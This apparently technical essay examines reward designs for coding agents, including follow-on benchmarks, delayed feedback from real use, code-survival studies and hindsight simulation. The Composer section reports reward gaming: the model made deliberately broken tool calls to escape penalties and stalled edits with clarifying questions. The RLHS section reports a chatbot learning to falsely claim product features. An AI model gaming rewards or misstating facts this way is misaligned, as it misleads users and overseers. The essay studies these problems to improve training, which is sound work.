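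At each stage the agent gets the new specification and its own code from the previous stage, but not the conversation that produced the code. The specification describes only what the program does when run, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. The agent can't see the tests. A stage counts as strictly solved if the code passes every test, including those from all earlier stages. A second score, "in isolation", leaves out the earlier stages' tests.

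Orlanski and colleagues also track erosion, the measure that Chapados and colleagues later used in their complexity reports, and verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines of code

A set of 137 rules identifies wasteful patterns, such as an intermediate name that the program uses only once. A line that breaks several rules counts once.

The paper first appeared in March 2026, and its revised version covers 15 models. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of stages under strict scoring and 28.1% in isolation. No model solved every stage of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 handled each new command-line option by copying the same pair of branches, and the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

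Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-written Python projects on GitHub. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough, because the agents were building programs from scratch while many of the human projects were mature.

Newer models have been tested less thoroughly. In September, the Agentic AI Foundation reported runs by Horthy on six of the problems, which total 30 stages. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each strictly solved 10 stages, or 33.3%, and two runs of Kimi K3 solved eight and seven. Even if the stages were independent, 10 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 51%. The six problems may also be easier than the rest, so the 33.3% cannot be compared with the 14.8%. In a German news article from November,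 *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, Dobler (2026) reports that agents now write better code but rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions.

Orlanski and colleagues prompted three models to avoid a list of wasteful and over-engineered patterns. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The programs were cleaner by these measures, but the agent was no better at extending them. A reward for low erosion would therefore have favoured the new prompt, while a reward for follow-on success would have favoured the old one. The lower solve rate does not prove that the simpler structure did harm, because the instruction may have distracted the model from correctness.

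SlopCodeBench has agents start each later stage only from their own earlier code, so a low score at the fifth stage may only mean that the stage is hard. This would matter less in training, where all the passing attempts at a first task would face the same follow-on tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks could not explain differences between their scores.

### SWE-CI

In SlopCodeBench, the later specifications are the same whatever code the agent has written. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives each new requirement from the current state of the code. Each of its 100 tasks uses two snapshots of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. The goal is to pass the later snapshot's tests.

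In each round, an agent called the architect reads the failing tests and the current code, then writes up to five requirements in plain language. A second agent, the programmer, implements them without running the tests. The tests then run, and the next round starts from whatever the programmer left, for at most 20 rounds. If c_i is the code at the start of round i and c* is the later snapshot, then:

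requirement_i = require(c_i, c*)

c_(i+1) = code(requirement_i, c_i)

If the programmer breaks a feature in round three, repairing it can become a requirement in round four, so an agent that keeps breaking features spends its rounds on repairs.

To score the code, let n(c) be the number of target tests that it passes, and let c_0 be the starting code. The *normalized change* is:

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c_0)) / (n(c*) − n(c_0)), if n(c) is at least n(c_0)

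a(c) = (n(c) − n(c_0)) / n(c_0), otherwise

A value of 1 means that the agent has closed the whole gap, and −1 means that it has broken every test that passed at the start. The final score is a weighted average over the N rounds:

EvoScore = (γ a(c_1) + γ² a(c_2) + … + γ^N a(c_N)) / (γ + γ² + … + γ^N)

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones, whereas an ordinary discount factor would make them count less. Suppose one agent reaches 0.6 in the first of three rounds and stays there, while another reaches 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The first agent scores higher with γ = 1, by 0.60 to 0.57, but the second scores higher with γ = 1.5, by 0.66 to 0.60.

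Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Within each company, newer models always scored higher than older ones. But most models broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half.

If EvoScore were used as a training reward, a low score could reflect either poor earlier code or a lack of skill at the next requirement, and the reward would not separate the two. Orlanski and colleagues also object that benchmarks built on project histories start from human code, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own early design decisions. This objection is too strong for SWE-CI, where every round builds on the agent's previous rounds. People did choose the overall design, though, as they do in much real work.

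### Passing every check

Under a standard that Horthy proposed and PostHog describes, code is good if it passes every check of a specification revealed gradually. The standard needs no definition of good design, because a bad design should make some later check fail. Horthy likes that SlopCodeBench is staged, saying "That is exactly how you and I build projects."

Taken literally as a reward, the standard would give an attempt 1 only if every stage passed, which is too strict for current models. No model in Orlanski and colleagues' tests passed every stage of any problem, so every attempt would have earned 0 and the models would have learned nothing. Even if each stage had an independent 60% chance of success, only 8% of five-stage sequences would succeed. Averaging the follow-on scores would give partial credit. A developer could also start with two stages and add more as the model improves.

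The standard also doesn't account for effort, so an agent that discards its program and rewrites it at every stage can still pass all the checks. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Across 33 tasks, cleaner code did not change whether the agent finished, but it reduced the footprint of the agent's work. A follow-on score should therefore probably deduct for effort, such as the tokens the successor used.

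A limited search found no published work that trains a model on follow-on tasks in this way. SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI only evaluate finished models. None of the issue-resolution rewards that Masud and colleagues survey comes from later work on the same code. So the effect of maintenance-based rewards on an agent's habits is still a prediction.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

The same successor may solve a follow-on task on one try and fail on the next, so a few results reveal little about the code. Suppose a good change gives the successor a 50% chance of success and a worse one 44.4%, a gap as large as SWE-Maintain's 5.6 points on new tasks. The number of trials needed for each version is:

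n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 1,250 trials per version. GPT 5.5 cost $1.51 per stage in SlopCodeBench, so comparing these two changes at that price would cost about $3,800. Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect. Telling 50% from 25% takes about 55 per version.

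With only four follow-on tasks per change, the worse change would score higher than the better one 30% of the time, lower 43% of the time, and the same otherwise. These scores are still useful for training, because not every change has to be judged correctly. The successor's luck is as likely to help a bad change as a good one, so its effect averages out over many attempts and over the many tasks in which the same habit appears.

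Suppose a training step has 25,000 coding attempts, roughly as many as in Xiaomi's procedure, and half of them pass. A fifth of the passing changes contain a certain shortcut, and every passing change gets one follow-on task. This gives 10,000 follow-on tasks on clean changes and 2,500 on changes with the shortcut. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of 5.6 points is easy to detect after a single step.

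Training with the bonus can also use groups in which every attempt passes, which ordinary training drops. But dividing by the standard deviation is risky for these groups. Suppose ten equally good changes pass, each gets one follow-on task, and five of those tasks succeed by luck. With w = 0.5, the bonus formula gives rewards of 1.5 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Dividing by that turns advantages of +0.25 and −0.25 into +1 and −1, about as large as those for passing or failing the task itself.

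One follow-on task for each passing change adds 12,500 attempts to the 25,000, and four add 50,000. If each cost as much as a first attempt, Xiaomi's $2.6 million bill would rise to about $3.9 million or $7.8 million. Training would also slow down, because a chain of four follow-on tasks delays the reward by roughly the length of four more attempts. If the system updates the policy in the meantime, the scores will be for attempts by an older version. A developer could limit the cost by adding follow-on tasks to only a sample of the first tasks.

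### Will the simulated future resemble the real one?

Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a poor choice of follow-on tasks. If no task requires the payments program to report an unreadable amount, the broad handler will look harmless however many trials the developer runs.

SWE-Maintain replays a project's own history to get realistic tasks. But the tests from that history may reject reasonable alternatives, and the model may have seen the later changes during pretraining. *SWE-Future* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tries to forecast future work instead. It collected the issues and accepted changes visible in 80 Python projects on 28 November 2025. A program grouped these by type of work and by recurring terms, and turned the groups with enough evidence into 260 forecasts. For the web server uvicorn, for example, it predicted more fixes for programs that hang.

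A judge then compared each forecast with the most similar change from the next six months. It rated 42.7% as strong matches. Another 15.4% matched only the type of work or the part of the project, and Zhao and colleagues add the two groups to get 58.1%. This is a modest success, because the forecasts are broad and the paper gives no rate for forecasts made without evidence. A busy project will probably fix some bug of a given kind within six months anyway. The match for uvicorn, which the judge rated as strong, replaced fixed waiting times with repeated checks, partly in the project's tests.

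The researchers generated 200 tasks, with tests and reference solutions, from the forecasts that matched. One task concerns click, a library for command-line programs, which should offer "straße" as a completion when a user types "STRAS", but its way of comparing letters misses the match. The researchers wanted tasks that models had not already seen, so the tasks start from the project's existing code. To serve as maintenance-based feedback, they would have to run on each agent's version of the code instead. The procedure also rejects tasks that require changes across a whole project, because a small test cannot check them, though these are often the tasks where a bad design causes the most trouble.

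### Building for extensions that never come

If every training task has a sequel, the agent may learn to over-prepare for one, even if the sequels are realistic. For example, when asked to fix one bank's import, it might build a general framework for any bank.

Suppose the framework lowers the agent's chance of passing by 0.05, because there is more to get wrong, but adds 0.20 to the value of the change if a new bank is added. The framework is then worth building if the chance of a new bank is above 25%. If training always adds a bank, building the framework gains 0.15 per task, and the policy learns to do it. If only one real project in ten ever adds a bank, building it loses 0.03 per task on average.

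A developer can reduce this problem by giving some first tasks no follow-up and drawing many of the follow-ups from unrelated parts of the project. The mix should match how often real projects need each kind of change. Penalizing unnecessary code would also help, but it brings back the difficulties of scoring code by metrics.

### Weeks of use

Follow-on tasks simulate new requests much better than they simulate use. A training system could feed the payments program thousands of artificial files, but none would have a comma in the amount unless the person who wrote the generator had thought to include that case.

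Some problems also appear only after more changes than training can practically include. Horthy thinks that, at the pace teams now ship code, agents begin to struggle after three to six months of work on a project. A SlopCodeBench problem has at most eight stages. If the damage grows slowly and then becomes severe, a chain of that length could end before the successor has any trouble.

### Code that only agents can maintain

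A successor that is also a model may complete its tasks even when people find the code unreadable. The cleanliness study suggests that this risk is real, since messier code did not stop agents from finishing. If training counts only the successor's passes, it does not reward keeping the code clear for people.

Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, draws on work measuring code quality at the software company Earendil to argue that agents "can't really deal with the slop either". If so, a long enough chain of follow-on tasks would penalise much of the code that people dislike. But people and agents have different limits. An agent can search a large project quickly and read four copies of a function without getting tired, whereas a programmer called in during an outage has to understand the code in minutes.

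Using people as successors throughout training would cost far too much. A developer could instead give people a few hundred follow-on tasks that the model successor has also done, and measure how long they take and how often they succeed. If the same changes are hard for both people and the model to build on, the model's results can be used in place of people's. Otherwise the reward needs a separate score for readability.

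## Can training wait for what happens to the code in real use?

Instead of simulating later work, a developer could release the model and use *delayed feedback*, a reward based on what happens to the code in real use after the episode. The developer logs every change the agent makes, along with the request and the model version. Later, the developer checks whether people kept the change, reverted it (undid it entirely), rewrote it, or traced an incident such as an outage to it. Changes that people kept earn a reward, and the others earn a penalty. In the payments program, the broad exception handler would earn a penalty once the ledger went wrong, even if nobody had predicted the comma.

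### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, already trains on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its Composer model. Ordinary training environments imitate a programmer's computer well, but imitating the programmer is much harder. Cursor therefore serves the current version of Composer to its customers, records how they respond, and converts the responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks on benchmarks that it has not become worse, and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from customer sessions.

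Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no baseline rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter. All three measures improved, though, and they were taken during real work. An earlier Cursor model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, also learned from users' reactions. Cursor reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

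Real use provides less information per task than simulation. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says that a simulated task can have 16 or 128 attempts, while a real request gets only one. GRPO therefore has no group of attempts at the same task from which to calculate the mean reward it subtracts. The developer has to compare each attempt with attempts at other requests, which may have been easier or harder. Cursor needs very large batches to see progress despite this noise. Paying customers also experience the failed attempts, so the model has to be good before this kind of training can start.

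Composer found two ways to game the reward. One arose because Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Discarded examples can't directly reinforce anything, so the broken calls probably increased because penalties for failed attempts made real attempts at hard tasks less likely, while broken calls were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

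The second trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is often appropriate, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

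Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in real use than in simulation, because users who want to get something done will notice when they don't get it. This argument is plausible for both of these tricks, but it does not apply to the broad exception handler, which gives users what they asked for on the day they asked. Most Composer sessions are short, and Cursor receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An attentive user may object to a swallowed exception in that hour, and the model can be trained on that objection. If the user doesn't object, the handler counts as an edit that stayed in the codebase. Cursor's method therefore adds human judgement to the reward, but it does not account for defects that people find weeks later.

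### A hundred versions later

Cursor could wait longer before scoring an edit. But with a 21-day window and a new version every five hours, it would release about 100 versions before the first score arrived. In Patel, Liao and colleagues' collection of accepted changes that later needed a repair, the median gap between the change and its repair was 88 days, or about 420 versions.

If Cursor stopped updating the model while it waited three weeks for scores, it would make about 17 updates a year instead of about 1,750. Alternatively, it could keep releasing a version every five hours and train each one on the latest scores, but those scores would be for attempts by a model from three weeks earlier.

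That lag can make training overshoot. Suppose the model writes broad exception handlers in 20% of its attempts, and the first scores show that they cause trouble. The next update makes these handlers rarer. But for three more weeks, the scores still come from versions that wrote them 20% of the time, so each of the next 100 updates reduces their use further. By the time the scores reflect the first correction, the model may avoid catching exceptions even where it should.

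Cursor avoids this by keeping its data *on-policy*, or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that made the attempts. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor is trying to shorten the cycle for stability but will have to lengthen it again as agents take on longer tasks. Feedback would then come every few hours, which is still far short of three weeks.

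### Correcting for an old policy

There is a standard correction for data from an old policy, called *importance sampling*. It multiplies each attempt's contribution to the update by a probability ratio:

w = P_new / P_old

P_old is the probability the old policy gave to everything it wrote in the attempt, and P_new is the probability the current policy gives to the same text. Suppose the old policy wrote handlers 20% of the time and the current one writes them 5% of the time. Among 100 old attempts, each of the 20 with a handler gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so together they count as 5 attempts. Each of the 80 clean fixes gets 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so together they count as 95. The weighted attempts now have the same mix as the current policy's output, which removes the overshoot.

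With two options, the ratio is harmless. But an attempt consists of thousands of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all of them:

w = (p_new,1 / p_old,1) × (p_new,2 / p_old,2) × … × (p_new,T / p_old,T)

Small changes multiply across tokens, so w is about 22,000 if the current policy makes each of 10,000 tokens 0.1% more likely, and about 0.00005 if it makes each one 0.1% less likely. In practice some tokens become more likely and others less, so much of the change cancels, but less cancels as the policies drift apart. The next table assumes the changes are independent from token to token and shows how many fresh attempts would give an equally precise update.

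| Typical change in a token's probability | Typical change in the probability of a 10,000-token attempt | Fresh attempts worth as much as 25,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | factor of 2.7 | 9,200 |
| 2% | factor of 7.4 | 460 |
| 3% | factor of 20 | 3 |

The correction is right on average, but a few attempts with enormous weights dominate each update. Researchers track this with the *effective sample size*:

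ESS = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Ten attempts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 10 and the other nine have weights of 0.1 each, the effective sample size is about 1.2.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stable Asynchrony* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with attempts that were 10 updates old. The effective sample size shrank and then collapsed, the policy changed abruptly, and accuracy dropped sharply. They had already capped the weights at 8, which delayed the collapse longer than the other limits they tried. A cap also introduces a bias, because an attempt gets a weight of only 8 even if the current policy is 1,000 times as likely to make it as the older policy was.

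Huang and colleagues' remedy is to make each update smaller when the effective sample size is low, and to choose the baseline subtracted from the rewards so that it minimises noise. With both changes, training stayed stable on attempts up to 128 updates old, which is more than the 100 versions in a three-week wait. However, the models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and were solving mathematics and reasoning problems. In the study's one experiment with long sessions and tool use, the attempts were only two updates old. Cassano describes each of Cursor's updates as very large, so 100 of them may change a model much more than 128 updates did in the study. The remedy also keeps training stable partly by reducing how much the model learns from unreliable data.

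Other systems limit how old the data can get. A method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) discards the stalest attempts first when too many are waiting. With a three-week wait, all the attempts would be about equally stale, so the method would have no fresher ones to keep.

The correction also needs the old probabilities, but *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the policy version needed to compute them may no longer be available. A developer who planned to wait three weeks would have to store each token's probability when the model wrote it. Even then, Cassano notes, the serving and training systems can compute different probabilities for the same token from the same model version, and these discrepancies multiply as well.

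No weighting can supply information about code that the old policy never wrote. If the current model has picked up a new kind of shortcut, the first scores for it won't arrive for three weeks. Late outcomes may be more useful for training a separate model to predict problems, since that model can learn from code regardless of who wrote it.

### Does code from agents survive?

A developer who accepts the delay can most easily measure whether the code is still there. *Survival* is the share of added lines that remain unchanged after a given time, and *churn* is the share of lines in the affected files that people or agents add or change again. Both can be calculated from the project's history without access to its users or servers.

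Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected 111,969 public pull requests from June to August 2025, made by people and by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and Devin). For each of the six groups, they drew 1,560 commits from merged pull requests, balanced by project popularity. They used the first commit with real changes in each pull request, because later ones may mix the agent's work with a reviewer's. They checked the added lines after three days, one week and three weeks.

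At all three points, human commits had kept all their added lines more often than any agent's commits. Nearly half of the human commits were still intact after three days. The differences were statistically significant but small, with Cliff's delta ranging from −0.05 to −0.14 on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means that every human commit survived better than every agent commit. Agents' commits also had higher churn, and most of the rework came within the first few days. Popescu and colleagues suggest using churn after merging as a signal for fine-tuning models.

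Part of the gap may come from the measurement. It starts at the first commit, so corrections made during review can count against the agent. Large changes are also less likely to survive intact. The median human pull request changed about 60 lines, and the median Claude Code pull request changed 376. If each line independently had a 99% chance of surviving, all 60 lines would survive 55% of the time, but all 376 would survive only 2% of the time. A reward based on this measure would favour small commits, whatever their quality.

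Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied roughly the same design to 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 projects. They tracked individual lines from the merge onward. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged. The share was higher for Copilot (96.1%) and Codex (93.2%) and lower for Devin (88.6%), Claude Code (81.8%) and Cursor (77.2%). But agents and people often work on different projects, and some projects change much faster than others. When Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same project, only Copilot differed from people, and its lines lasted longer.

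The rankings of agents conflict too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a human baseline. Kraishan measured churn by counting later commits to each pull request's most-changed file over 90 days, relative to the size of the change. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Code had the lowest churn in that study, but it stood out for high churn in Popescu and colleagues' data. When Rahman and colleagues applied Kraishan's design to their own data and allowed for differences between projects, no agent's churn differed from that of people.

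Rewarding raw survival would therefore mostly reward the model for working on projects where code rarely changes. The developer could correct for this by subtracting each project's average survival rate, but would also have to choose between counting lines and counting pull requests. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, so with a reward per line it would outweigh hundreds of others. Across projects, Devin's code appeared to last slightly longer than human code when each line counted equally, but less long when each pull request counted equally.

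### Bad code that stays and good code that goes

Code survival would be a poor measure of quality even if it were measured perfectly. Programmers leave bad code alone when they are afraid of breaking it. They also delete good code when plans change. If the shop switches banks, somebody will remove the old bank's import program, however well the agent wrote it.

Changes of plan can bias a reward for code survival as well as add noise to it, because code quality affects how readily people change the code. A short function with a clear purpose is easy to replace when requirements change. A tangled function that half the program depends on may stay for years because replacing it is risky, and the reward would then favour it.

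There is good evidence that faulty code can last. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) ran static analysers on the code before and after about 302,600 commits that AI tools had written or co-written in 6,299 public projects. It found 484,366 new problems, 89% of them matters of style or structure. In Python, the most common kind concerned exception handling. Of the problems that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project, as were 22.8% of those more than nine months old. The true figure may be higher, because the study counted a problem as gone if somebody deleted the file for an unrelated reason. The study does not show why the problems stayed, and analysers raise false alarms, so some of the flagged code may have been fine.

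Some of Liu and colleagues' examples suggest that people do not fix the worst faults first. A maintainer removed a harmless unused variable after one day. In another project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, which caused a runtime error. That bug survived for more than three weeks, and a similar one elsewhere survived for 42 days. A reward based on 21 days of survival would have penalised the unused variable and scored both real bugs as clean. But these are a few selected cases, so they don't establish a pattern.

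Most rewrites don't fix defects. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify why 5,303 later commits modified the code, and corrected the results for the models' known errors. About one in four commits fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. In a sample of 20 cases where Devin changed its own merged code, 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series of similar ones. Penalising every rewrite would discourage an agent from finishing its work.

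A developer could penalise only the rewrites that repair something, but that requires knowing the reason for each rewrite. Rules that look for keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human labels (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In an earlier version of the researchers' rules, the keyword "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. A reward with that bug would have depended partly on whether an agent added that line. Language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, at around 0.7, so identifying the reasons for rewrites looks manageable.

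### Defects that nobody has found yet

Counting only repairs has a flaw like the one behind Composer's two tricks, where the reward scored missing information as a good result. When the window closes, a change with an undiscovered defect looks the same as a change with no defect. The pytest fault described earlier surfaced after 23 days, two days too late for a 21-day window. In the payments program, the window would close before a customer complained about the missing payments.

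Suppose defects are found at a constant rate, half of them within 88 days, the median in Patel, Liao and colleagues' collection. Only about 15% would be found in the first 21 days. Statisticians call the remaining cases *censored*, because the observer knows only that nothing had happened by the end of the window. If every kind of defect took equally long to find, the developer could correct for this by dividing each penalty by the share found in the window, which would make it about 6.6 times as large. The total penalty would be right on average, though much noisier. But some kinds of defect take far longer to find than others. The correction would be too small for those, and training would shift the model toward the defects that stay hidden longest.

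Serious failures are also rare. Suppose one in 1,000 clean changes leads to an incident within the window, and two in 1,000 changes with a certain shortcut do. By the formula used earlier for follow-on tasks, a developer would need about 23,500 changes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with as many users as Cursor can collect that many for a common shortcut, but probably not for each of the hundreds of rarer ones. Also, 998 of every 1,000 changes with the shortcut would cause no incident and so earn full marks.

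Incident records are becoming easier to collect. In September 2026, Cursor released a bot called Rollouts. Lalkaka writes in *Bots for the last mile* that it follows a change from pull request to production and flags regressions. A log of this tracking could link an agent's change to the problems that followed. Even with good logs, tying a failure to one change is difficult because many failures arise from several changes that were each harmless alone.

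The logs would also contain some of a customer's most sensitive information. Cursor can score an edit after an hour by looking at little more than the session in which it made the edit, but scoring it after three weeks would require continuing access to private code and, for incidents, to records of what failed and whom it affected. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to refuse, and late defects in their software are among the most damaging, so the changes that matter most could be missing from the training data. Public projects avoid the privacy problem but are a poor substitute. About three quarters of the Codex pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected were in projects with no GitHub stars, and many such projects may have no users to report a fault.

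## Can finished work be regraded with hindsight?

*Retrospective feedback* is a new score for a finished episode, based on what happened afterward or a prediction of it. In one form, a developer rescores an attempt after its consequences have appeared, either in practice or in a simulation. In the other, a model learns from old repositories, which record what became of each change, to predict how much harm a change will cause later. The developer subtracts the predicted harm from the current reward, and so doesn't have to wait for every outcome.

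### Later tests for earlier tasks

Suppose a shop had adopted one of the ten attempts at the payments fix. When its ledger goes wrong, the developer gets the bank file with the comma and can run all ten stored attempts on it, which scores even the nine that nobody used. But those scores would describe an old version of the policy. To avoid that, the developer can add the file to the task's tests and have the current model try the task again.

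Patel and colleagues' benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of changes that already have this form. An attempt could earn a reward of 1 only if it passes both the original tests and those from the later repair. Such pairs are scarce, however. Patel and colleagues started with 11,609 candidates and found 492 valid ones, about 4%.

Training on such tests would have to teach agents to notice defects, since they can already repair them. When five models received a description of the later defect, they fixed it 91% of the time. Without the description, they solved the original task and avoided the defect 20% of the time. A prompt to consider edge cases and unstated details raised that rate from 18% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost only two points on the original tasks, but lowered it for Claude Sonnet 5. So at least some models can anticipate more defects than they do by default, and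 a reward could train them to do so routinely. But reinforcement works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In one task, a change in the order of operations made a library read a data source twice when it could be read only once. The repair took one line, yet all eleven models tested missed the problem.

Later tests can also encourage unnecessary defensive code. Patel and colleagues note that their score does not penalise it. In 83 of the 212 cases, the later test fails because the program raises an error, and adding a broad exception handler might make some of those tests pass by suppressing the error.

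### Advice judged after the purchase

A simulation can supply consequences that were never recorded. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that give advice in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). People who rate advice as soon as they hear it have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences their prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn high ratings by making people too optimistic.

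In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products. The chatbot sees a table of their prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

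A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations with the chatbot. In ordinary training, it chose the better conversation right after deciding what to buy, while in hindsight training it was first told whether the product met the requirement. Each kind of training used 10,000 comparisons. Under ordinary training, the chatbot's ratings rose while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim 8K resolution for products that lacked it.

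Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two finished chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row resembles the two payments fixes, which earned the same score on the day of submission. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

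The method tolerates an imperfect simulator because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product. A simulator error can make a score wrong, but the chatbot's claims can't cause that error. This protection is harder to get for code, because a model that predicts what will happen to the payments program has to read the program, and a reassuring comment in the code could mislead it.

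A developer could restore much of the protection with a two-step simulation. First, a model that has not seen the fix lists events that may occur in the coming year, such as a new currency or a comma in large amounts. The training system then creates a file for each event and runs every attempt on it. The rater compares the resulting ledgers and error messages instead of the code. This would still not test events missing from the list.

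Code also differs from shopping advice because a coding agent may have no information showing that its change has a defect. The chatbot had the correct information about which products had 8K resolution and only had to stop misstating it. A change to a program may also interact with months of later decisions, whereas a purchase has one outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

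### Hindsight about single steps

Two methods from 2026 use hindsight for credit assignment among the steps of an attempt. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization (HCAPO). When an attempt ends, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and recomputes how probable each of its actions was. The credit for step t is:

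Q_t = ρ_t × γ^(T−t) × R

R is the reward at the end of the attempt, T is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. The ratio ρ_t compares the action's recomputed probability with the average for the attempt, so actions that look likely given the success get more credit. HCAPO then adds a normalised version of Q_t to the GRPO advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

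*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second model, the reflector. The reflector reads what happened after each action and writes advice for that moment. The policy then gets the advice in its prompt, and the change in each action's probability serves as an estimate of its advantage:

advantage of action a ∝ log P(a, with advice) − log P(a, without advice)

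In a simple world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, this method needed about a hundredth as many samples as plain averaging. On four tasks in a small grid world, training on these estimates matched ordinary reinforcement learning with fewer samples.

Both methods redistribute the reward an attempt has already received and don't add one that arrives after the episode. In the formula for Q_t, R multiplies everything. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), whose *RELACE* method builds on HCAPO, point out that a reward of zero therefore gives zero credit at every step, whatever the hindsight scores. In the payments example, the attempt with the broad handler has a reward of 1. Knowing that the tests passed may make the handler look like a good move, so HCAPO could reinforce it more strongly than GRPO does. A reflector might flag the handler, but only from general knowledge of code, as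 a judge model would, because the record it reads ends with the tests. Once another source has revealed the later harm, these methods could become useful by directing the penalty at the handler instead of the whole attempt.

### A predictor that is usually wrong when it warns

Researchers have long trained models to predict which changes will cause bugs, so that reviewers can check those changes first. This is *just-in-time defect prediction*. The usual training labels come from a method called SZZ, which takes a later repair and traces the repaired lines back to the change that last touched them. The predictor learns to recognise such changes from their size, their code, the history of the files and other clues. A developer could use its output in the reward:

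r = end-of-episode reward − b × predicted late cost

The weight b sets the size of the penalty. The prediction is available as soon as the agent submits its change, so training doesn't have to wait. A limited search found no published work that trains an agent with such a predictor.

Suppose that 5% of passing changes cause a later bug. This is a realistic figure. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests by agents and found a verified repair within 30 days for 4.5%. Suppose also that the predictor catches 70% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and that a flag counts as a predicted late cost of 1. For 1,000 changes, this gives:

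| | Changes | Flagged | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 50 | 35 | 0.7b |
| Clean | 950 | 190 | 0.2b |

Only 35 of the 225 flags, about 16%, are correct. A programmer would soon stop reading such warnings. The reward can still train the agent, because on average a defective change loses 0.5b more than a clean one. If the false alarms fall at random, they only add noise.

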